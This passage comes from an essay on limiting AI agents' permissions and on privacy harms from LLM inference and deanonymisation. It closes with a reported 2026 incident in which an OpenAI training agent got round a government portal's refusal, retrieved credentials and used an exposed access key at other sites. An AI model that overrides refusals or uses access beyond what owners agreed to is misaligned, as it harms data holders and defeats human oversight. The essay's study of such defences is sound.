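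*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that the default settings of agent frameworks often treat showing a tool to an agent as permission to use it. An agent given a banking tool to check one balance may then also be able to make any payment the tool supports.

### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which developers can limit an agent's rights. The table applies them to an agent booking a dentist's appointment.

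| Level | What the limit controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The calendar and the booking tool, but not the bank |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No booking until the agent has found a free time |
| Argument | What the agent can do with the tool | Appointments at one practice, next week only |
| Data | How much information comes back | Free and busy times, without the names of other appointments |
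| Delegation | What a sub-agent (a helper the agent starts) inherits | A helper that compares times cannot book |

The data level protects privacy the most, because even a read-only calendar tool could show the agent that its user has an appointment with a divorce lawyer. The argument level does more to limit harm, because it can allow a £40 payment for a dental bill and block one that would empty the account.

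The large cloud companies already let customers restrict broad categories of tools, but according to Surapani and colleagues, these controls do not tie an agent's rights to the task a particular user gave it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for programming agents that sets a limit on rights for the whole task before the agent has read any files. Sub-agents can receive only rights within that limit, so text in a file cannot raise it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that rights spread over several agents may combine. If one agent can read patient files and another can send e-mail, the two together could send a patient file to a stranger.

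### Booking a dentist's appointment

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a check-up at Elm Street Dental next week, after three." A short policy for this invented task might read:

1. Allow the free-times tool for 12–16 October.
2. Allow the booking tool if the practice is Elm Street Dental, the date is 12–16 October, the start time is 15:00 or later and the notes field is empty.
3. Ask the user before sending their insurance number to Elm Street Dental.
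4. Refuse everything else.

The agent then proposes three calls.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get free times, 12–16 October | Allow | It matches rule 1 |
| Send the insurance number to Elm Street Dental | Ask | Rule 3 leaves this to the user |
| Search e-mail for "dentist" | Refuse | No rule allows it |

The agent may have had a sensible reason for the e-mail search, such as finding the date of the last check-up. But the search could also have returned a dispute over a bill or a letter about a child's surgery. After the refusal, the agent can book without the date or ask the user for it.

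Rule 2 shows how hard it is to write even a small policy. Requiring an empty notes field stops the agent from telling the practice about the user's unrelated medical history, but also from mentioning a penicillin allergy, which the dentist should know about. A better rule might have the program prompt the user about any note, though this would add another interruption.

### Writing the policy by hand, or having a model draft it

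The dentist policy follows the format of Progent, a permission system for AI agents (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). Each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool when the tool's arguments meet certain conditions. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. It then sends the agent the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, so the policy has to cover those other tools.

People can write Progent's rules by hand, but they may make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees then depend heavily on the rules being correct and complete. Shi and colleagues also think it impractical to write separate rules by hand for every request. In their current version, a language model drafts the rules from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside, and can propose changes as the agent learns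 more.

Because someone could trick that model, Progent checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. The solver works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. In the dentist example, Progent could narrow the booking rule to Tuesday at 16:00 on its own. Adding a right to search e-mail would need approval. The agent's rights can therefore only shrink unless a person, or a setting that a person chose, lets them grow.

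Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. The initial policy, without later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%. On ASB, a second set of tests, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

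These tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion in AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. Hand-written rules also stopped every attack in ASB.

The AgentDojo results mostly concern harmful actions. In every task, Shi and colleagues allowed read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive, so the tests are weaker evidence about whether Progent would keep an agent from reading too much. Progent also can't stop a harmful choice among permitted calls, such as buying a worse product because its seller misled the agent.

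### Working out permissions from the tools

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both hand-written policies, which require security expertise, and policies that rely on a language model's judgement. MiniScope starts from the permissions that the agent's tools need. Online services usually arrange these in a hierarchy, so that permission to manage a calendar includes permission to see when its owner is free. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope assigns weights to permissions and calculates which set covers the agent's plan with the lowest total weight.

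This works well when one permission contains another. If the agent only needs to see free times, for example, it should get the narrower calendar permission. But suppose it needs the dentist's phone number and could find it in either the user's contacts or a folder of old e-mails. Neither permission includes the other, so which one counts as the minimum depends on the weight somebody assigned to each. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their lowest-weight set is unique.

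The method also takes the agent's plan as given. If the plan is to read a whole mailbox, the method can find the smallest set of permissions for doing that, but somebody still has to ask whether the task needs the mailbox.

### Inferring the policy from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which treats the user's request as the permission. PAuth is meant to improve on OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on someone's account at another service without learning the password. OAuth can allow an agent to make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to a single transfer of $100 to Bob.

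Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. PAuth would handle the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent cannot change it, and Citi and Chase both receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the payment Chase should expect, which is a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, paid to Citi.
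3. Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200 and signs the figure. The agent can pass the figure on but cannot alter it.
4. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from the user's request, for instance by changing an amount or using a different tool. PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without extra questions and blocked all 634 calls. When a call is blocked, the service asks the user, who could still approve it. The user would at least see a precise question about $301 instead of a general one about transfers.

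The perfect score depends on Sharma and colleagues' assumption that each request has only one meaning. "Book me a dentist" would not meet that assumption unless somebody first settled which dentist and when. Requests that depend on an unstructured file are also a problem. If the user wants a message sent to the third address in a contacts file, for example, the service must ask about the address, or the agent must add it to the request for the user to confirm.

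PAuth's approach to security reduces privacy, because every service involved sees the full request. If a user asks an agent to book a dental check-up and move a therapy session to make room, the dental practice would learn about the therapy. AirGapAgent is designed to keep such details from outsiders.

In PAuth, Sharma and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious. This is the strictest assumption about the agent, and it suits the aim of limiting harm from a misaligned system. If the services translate the request correctly and report their own data honestly, the agent cannot change the payment without triggering a question.

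### Setting mandatory rules

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, takes another approach, called mandatory access control. An administrator sets fixed rules for everyone, and agents can't override them. Each tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its actions are and whether its information comes from a trusted source. SEAgent records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and checks that path against the rules.

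One rule blocks a sensitive action if the path to it includes unverified outside information. Another stops the agent from sending e-mail after it has read highly sensitive personal data. A third covers the home with two agents, because the path to the door lock starts with the unvetted search agent. Rules can also require SEAgent to prompt the user.

SEAgent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, but its rules suited the attacks. In another set of tests, the attacker tried to steal data by e-mail, which is exactly what one of the rules forbids. Ji and colleagues tested the defence against confused deputies only on the door-lock case. They did not use the rules in their larger test with several agents.

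They also measured how SEAgent affects ordinary work, using tasks from the API-Bank collection. The table compares it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools separate. "Correct" is the share of tool calls that matched the expected answer, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless tasks that the system treated as attacks.

| Tools needed | Correct, unprotected | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | Wrongly flagged, IsolateGPT | Wrongly flagged, SEAgent |
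|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent caused much less disruption than IsolateGPT. But in a separate test with its memory component switched on, correctness on two-tool tasks was only 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Average correctness over all tasks fell less, from 73.0% to 68.3%.

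It wrongly flagged just two tasks, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors, as Ji and colleagues say, but it would also weaken the protection because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAgent, unlike Progent, allows any action that matches no rule. Under the rules that Ji and colleagues tested, the dentist's agent could freely search the user's e-mail. They wanted to stop outsiders from misusing an agent, and they assumed that an agent exceeds its rights only when an outsider prompts it to. That assumption would not hold for a misaligned AGI. SEAgent could enforce stricter rules, but somebody would have to write them.

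### The user knows the task but not the risks

All four systems need a policy that nobody is well placed to write. A security expert could write good rules for the dentist's appointment but doesn't know that the user is about to ask for one. The user knows, but may not realise that a calendar permission reveals the names of other appointments. Ji and colleagues say an agent exceeds its rights when it takes any action outside the smallest set that the request needs, but they concede that this set is often not known in advance.

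Asking the user about every step doesn't solve this. In the PAuth tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who nearly always say yes may well stop reading what they are approving. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking only at important moments, and showing the exact action, the data involved and what prompted the request. They would also let the user narrow the permission instead of only accepting or refusing it.

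Leaving the choice to the agent is no better. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 situations, in which six agents chose a tool with more rights than they needed in over 30% of cases. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading language models setting permissions both left out some that a task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a model stricter overall would fix the excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of the needed ones.

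A follow-up request makes the problem harder, because by then the agent may have read something an attacker wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the safe option is to clear the agent's memory and work out a new policy from the new request alone. The agent then loses what it has learned, and the user may have to explain everything again.

The most promising approach is for an expert to set outer limits without knowing the task, and for the user's request to narrow them. Progent supports this with fixed rules that no policy for a single task can override, and Noyan proposes limits based on an employee's role, along with a list of forbidden combinations. A hospital's security team can't predict which patient will phone to change an appointment, but it knows that an agent at the reception desk never needs to export the whole patient database. For an AGI, these outer limits would matter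 more than the task policy, because they don't depend on anyone understanding a complicated request correctly. They would still leave the agent with more access than any one task needs.

### Limiting what a model can compute

A permission check controls what an agent can do with its tools, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose applying least privilege inside the model. These "least-privilege language models" use only part of their internal computation for a given request, and the operator can restore the rest afterwards.

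A language model does much of its work by multiplying numbers by large tables of learned values, called matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace some of these matrices with a sum of simpler ones:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each *b* is a column of numbers and each *a* is a row, and multiplying the two gives a simple matrix. The privilege setting, *g*, determines how many of these matrices the model may add up, so a lower setting gives the model a cruder version of what it learned. If three of them contribute 6, 3 and 1 to one value in the table, that value is 10 when *g* is 3, 9 when *g* is 2 and 6 when *g* is 1.

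Dropping terms from an ordinary model tends to ruin it, so Rauba and colleagues train the model further, at the full setting and at randomly chosen lower ones. When the system is in use, one component assesses signs such as the risk or difficulty of a request, another chooses the setting and a third applies it.

Their first tests used simple puzzles, such as checking whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The accuracy of Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters, fell steadily as they lowered the setting, and fell most on hard puzzles. They also tried starting low and raising the setting whenever the model was uncertain. This reached the same accuracy targets with a lower average setting, but the model sometimes had to run more than once.

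They then tried to switch off particular subjects in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Lowering the setting in selected parts of the model reduced its exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving its scores in other subjects. They also looked for the missing ability in the model's internal activity and could recover much less of it at low settings. This suggests that the model had lost access to the ability and was not just refusing to use it.

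Rauba and colleagues call their results "overwhelming evidence that selective privilege allocation is feasible", which is too strong for such small models. They are more careful when discussing the method's impact, where they warn that clever prompts or further training might recover the suppressed abilities and say they don't yet know how far suppression can work in general. The protection also depends on choosing the right setting for each request. An operator would have to be careful about raising the setting when the model seems uncertain, because a misaligned model could have a reason to seem uncertain. The same controls could also let a company secretly censor answers or give some customers a worse model.

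Unlike filtering the training data, the method might let an operator switch off an AGI's understanding of people while it designs a transit network, and switch it back on when it has to clear out a dead person's house for the family. But as with filtering, an understanding of people is probably much harder to isolate than a subject like chemistry.

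## Private facts worked out from data that was allowed

An agent can keep to its permissions and still learn something its user never meant to reveal. Suppose an agent that books dental appointments can see only when its user is free. If the same fifty minutes are taken every Tuesday afternoon, the agent might guess that the user sees a therapist. The guess could be wrong, since the user might be taking piano lessons. The permission system can't block the guess, because the agent makes it without requesting any more data.

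### How three harmless facts can single someone out

Take an invented town with 20,000 adults. One of them writes in an online forum under a made-up name and mentions, over several months, that she teaches at a primary school, keeps bees and has twins. Suppose 1 in 50 adults in the town teaches at a primary school, 1 in 200 keeps bees and 1 in 40 has twins. If these facts are unrelated, the shares multiply:

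20,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/40 = 0.05

The first fact leaves about 400 people, the second leaves 2, and the third leaves 0.05. That is the average number of other people in the town who would fit the description, so there is a 95% chance that the writer is the only one. The facts may be related, but if teachers were four times as likely as the average adult to keep bees, the figure would rise only to 0.2, and she would still probably be the only match.

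To identify her, someone has to find the same facts elsewhere, perhaps on the school's staff page, in the beekeeping club's newsletter and in a local paper's birth announcements. A system may well have permission to read all three. Once it identifies her, it has also linked her name to the forum question about a drinking problem.

This kind of matching is older than language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. But identifying someone from ordinary writing took a skilled investigator hours. Nobody would go to that trouble for most people who used a pseudonym, so they were safe.

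### Guessing personal facts from ordinary posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could do much of this work cheaply. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to guess each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

GPT-4, the strongest of the nine models, got 85.5% of the facts right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (62.5%), and it got the location right for 86% of the writers. When one writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240th of the time.

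The researchers scored accuracy against their own answers, which they worked out by reading the same comments with the help of a search engine and the forum names. They counted only facts they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about facts that people could work out, and some of those readers' answers may have been wrong.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot designed to secretly find out where its users lived, their age and their sex. One copy of GPT-4 played the chatbot, and another played invented users, with instructions to reveal none of this. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time. An AGI that talks to people could learn about them in the same way, without opening any files.

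### Linking accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues went beyond guessing facts about writers and tried to identify them. They studied 338 people who had linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their profile on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They gave AI agents web access and a description of each person, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agents named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25. In nearly all the others they gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

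Lermen and colleagues then ran larger tests against fixed collections of accounts. The table shows how many people the models matched when they made the models cautious enough that 99% of their answers were correct. The older method is adapted from a well-known attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| What the researchers tried to match | Possible matches | Matched by older method | Matched by language models |
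|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| The same Reddit users in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| The same Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

These rates are probably too high for people who try hard to stay anonymous. People who link a forum account to a professional profile aren't hiding, and may well write more freely than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts.

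That depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. In the tests behind the table, all of them did. Outside a test, many accounts belong to people who are not in the other collection at all, and each one is an opportunity to name a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. *T* is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, *F* is the share it matches to the wrong person, and *N* is the share of the remaining accounts for which it still names somebody. Suppose *T* is 45% and both *F* and *N* are 0.5%. If every account has a match, 99% of the answers are correct. If only one account in a hundred has a match, 47% are correct, and most of the people the system names did not write the posts.

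A more cautious system would name fewer people and make fewer mistakes. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one of their methods could still find about 9% of those matches, with 90% of its answers correct. But the method would have to name somebody for no more than about one in a million accounts without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts.

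An agent may also identify somebody without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals while doing a harmless task, and did so more often when explicitly asked to. In the Netflix data, agents given the least information about each person identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. A hospital that asked an agent to look for trends in anonymised records might therefore also get a patient's name.

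### How well the defences hold

The simplest defence is to delete the revealing words. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with its place names removed. The tool worked best on facts that people had stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. On the facts that human readers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, although there were at most 23 of these.

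Newer methods use a language model to rewrite the text. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes one in which a simulated attacker guesses the writer's details and the program uses those guesses to improve the next version. Another method adds false clues so that an attacker guesses wrong. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) reports that its method lowered the risk of inference and preserved more of the meaning by considering which details the writer needs to make their point.

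*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) points out that many of these programs partly defeat their purpose by sending the private text to an outside company's model. *GRASP* (2026) instead trains a small model to do the guessing and rewriting. A rewrite that stops the simulated attacker may not stop a better one, so none of these tests can show that a text would be safe from an AGI.

Coarser data help for a while. If the teacher in the invented town had revealed only that she works in education (say, 1 in 10 adults), has an outdoor hobby (1 in 4) and has children (1 in 2), about 250 people would fit, though she couldn't have asked anyone for advice about her bees. Five more facts that are each true of one adult in three would reduce the 250 to about one.

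Developers can also train models to refuse, but in 2023 few did. Staab and colleagues report that Meta's models refused none of their requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. They add that many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to other sensitive topics in the comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how writers can add text to a post to make a model refuse to profile them. This method does not work on closed models, so for those, writers have to rewrite their posts instead.

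Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block this use of their models, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and watch for automated copying. These measures would make large-scale matching slower and more expensive, but they would do less to protect one person whose posts somebody has already saved.

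### What European law says about inferred facts

The GDPR lets organisations use sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, only under specific exceptions. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this restriction covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly.

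The case came from Lithuania, where a law against conflicts of interest required some people to declare their private interests. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the authorities published these declarations online, including information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Readers can usually work out a person's sexual orientation from the two partners' names together, though the partner's name alone doesn't reveal it. The Court held, as the law firm Wiggin explains, that data likely to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly also get the stronger protection. Another firm, Bird & Bird, thinks in *What is in a name?* that the Court could have read the GDPR more narrowly and treated the names as just names.

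Any reader could have drawn the inference in that case. It is less clear whether the ruling also covers inferences that only a very capable system could draw. If it does, a supermarket receipt could count as health data.

In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has since addressed data with the names removed. The guidelines matter because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under the draft, information is personal for a holder if it relates to a person whom that holder could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Even without a name, a person is identified if they can be told apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only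 one person does both.

The same records can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. A hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute can still identify the patients, so the records remain personal data for the hospital. They may be anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way to find out who the patients are. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) notes that the institute could then, in principle, train an AI on them without complying with the GDPR. A contractor who processed the same records on the hospital's instructions would have to treat them as personal data even if it could not identify the patients. The draft is open for comment until 30 October 2026 and may change.

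The EDPB also distinguishes an inferred fact from the data behind it. A bank might learn from anonymised records of old loans that people with certain characteristics often default, and conclude that a new applicant with those characteristics is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about her, but the old records can remain anonymous because she was never in them and they show only a general pattern.

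### When the holder is an AGI

Under the draft, a method of identifying people is not reasonably likely to be used if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, money and work. An AGI far better than people at linking data would remove many of the practical obstacles. The EDPB already expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper, and holds that anonymous data become personal again once the chance of identification is no longer insignificant. Whether a file is anonymous could therefore depend on who holds it, so a file that is anonymous for a clerk with a spreadsheet could be personal data for a company that runs an AGI.

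It might not stay anonymous for the clerk's employer either. In judging whether a holder of data could identify people, the EDPB counts the abilities of anyone the holder could easily hire. If any business could rent an AGI, most detailed records about individuals would therefore probably be personal data for most businesses. Averages over large groups would be safer, but totals for small groups can reveal facts about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them earn €480,000 combined. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

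Data could still count as anonymous for a holder who obeys a legal ban on identifying people. The EDPB generally assumes that people follow the law, but drops this assumption when there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as earlier violations in similar situations. It gives less weight to contracts than to laws. A company that had merely instructed its AGI not to identify anyone would presumably have a weak case for calling its data anonymous, especially if agents had ignored such instructions before.

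This is partly good news for Holmberg, who relies on the GDPR, because the law covers more of an AGI's data as the AGI gets better at linking it. But it is hard to know which data the law covers. The surest way to learn whether an AGI can identify the people in a file is to let it try, and by then it may have identified them. The EDPB recommends safety margins and regular reassessment, but a company cannot take back a file it published years ago as anonymous.

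### Limiting what a system may do with an inference

Withholding data still helps, because an AGI with less to read could link fewer people. In Lermen's test on film forums, at a setting where 90% of answers were correct, the models matched 3% of people who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. But access limits cannot guarantee that an AGI won't work out a particular fact, so Holmberg's proposal also needs rules about what the system may do with facts it has worked out.

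A rule against using or revealing a private fact has to apply however the system learned the fact. A lender could forbid its system to use an applicant's health in a decision, whether the system read about an illness in a medical record or guessed it from pharmacy payments. A newspaper could let an agent study anonymous comments but forbid it to reveal who wrote them.

Disclosure of a guess is much easier to police than its use, because a separate program can inspect what leaves the system. A program like Cheong's form checker might catch some guesses. But a refused loan looks the same whether the reason was a low income or a suspected illness. An auditor could compare applicants who differ only in their health, but would need their health records to do it.

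These rules mainly protect privacy, and they work best when the operator wants to follow them. They do less to limit harm from a misaligned system, which could use an inference without disclosing it. If the system worked out from permitted data that one of its engineers was in debt, it could choose that engineer to bribe, and a program checking its messages might not distinguish the bribe from a friendly offer of freelance work. Its operators would have a better chance of preventing this by restricting whom the system can contact and what it can pay for.

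## An agent that went past a refusal: the Medicare statistics portal in 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training and testing got into non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while looking for a health statistic. This Australian government website publishes figures about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. According to the Cyprus Mail, the intrusion may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, although OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

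### The search for a statistic

During training, OpenAI gives its models research questions so that they learn to find and analyse public information. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says the agent in this incident had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended it to use published statistics. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and ran without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

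The agent had difficulty finding the figure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. The agent turned to the Medicare portal at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

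The agent began by making routine requests for statistics on the portal. The portal refused some of them, and the agent found a way around the refusal. Information Age reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". According to OpenAI, the agent was still looking for the same statistic when it went on to read the portal's source code.

### What the agent reached

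OpenAI first said that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. On 28 September, it published a fuller account, which added that the agent had retrieved internal files and credentials (such as passwords or access keys) and had written files. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told the Australian authorities by e-mail that its review found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. The company may have learned more after that e-mail, and its account could change again.

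There is no sign that the incident exposed anyone's private information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held no individual claims, payments, bank details or medical histories. His statement is more reassuring than OpenAI's finding, which depends on reconstructing everything the agent did, because the agent could not have read records that the portal didn't hold.

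### How the news travelled

The table uses Australian dates and draws on both Information Age reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail |
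| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses it at a press conference in New York |

OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. It took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, and e-mailed an inbox where the public reports security problems. Staff did not see the message for a day and a half. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

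Much of this timeline comes from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

### Contacts with three other bodies

On 24 September, Marles said OpenAI's contacts with three other public bodies appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, but OpenAI's account four days later does not fit that description.

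| Body | What OpenAI says its agents did |
|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public crime map and received technical settings and logs as well |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and technical settings |

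OpenAI says its agents did not access individual medical or crime records, or survey responses that could identify anyone, at any of these bodies. It says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible.

The later timeline makes Marles's statement harder to defend, because in it the agent tried to get non-public data from the health institute before it went to the Medicare portal. He may have been right that the agent obtained only public information there, but only because its other attempts failed. He may also not have had OpenAI's fuller account when he spoke. The order also matters for the proposal, because the agent responded to one failed attempt by looking for a way in somewhere else.

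### The parliamentary hearing

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the Australian parliament's committee on AI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by then OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five government websites. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the e-mail.

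He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to report incidents with partial information. He also said staff chose the inbox because they saw a technical problem and wanted to contact technical people, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more, a search that goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

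OpenAI also promised or announced several changes:

- In the research environments concerned, models now read stored copies of web pages and have no live internet access.
- OpenAI has expanded its monitoring, and says the current system would have detected the June activity and alerted staff.
- It will notify affected organisations immediately and intervene at once if it finds agents capable of unauthorised actions.
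- It has paused training and evaluation that involve tools for its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards.

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, for Australia in particular, OpenAI promised to set up a task force with independent experts and to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.

### The government's response

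The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. The government also ordered a forensic investigation and a rapid review of how its agencies handle such incidents.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. By 1 December, the government was planning to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

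One recommendation is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply when a company's model does something harmful that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Hacking laws often depend on what somebody intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. Under the new offence, a court would examine the company's precautions instead.

People disagree about whether Australia needed new laws to deal with this incident. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so its statement does not establish that OpenAI acted legally. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. Australia's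 privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies asking for more regulation may not know how far existing rules already cover them.

### Needing data and being allowed to have it

Holmberg's wording ties access to what a decision requires, which causes a problem here. The task was legitimate, and the agent couldn't finish it without the missing figure. If the refused data contained that figure, a rule based only on what the task needed might have allowed access to them.

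The proposal needs a second condition, that whoever controls the data has agreed to the access. When the two conditions conflict, the agent should report that it could not find the figure in public sources. In June, that would have left one of OpenAI's training questions unanswered.

The case is mainly relevant to limiting harm. Data minimisation would not have prevented the break-in, since, according to Marles, the portal held no personal data about patients.

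### What better permissions would have prevented

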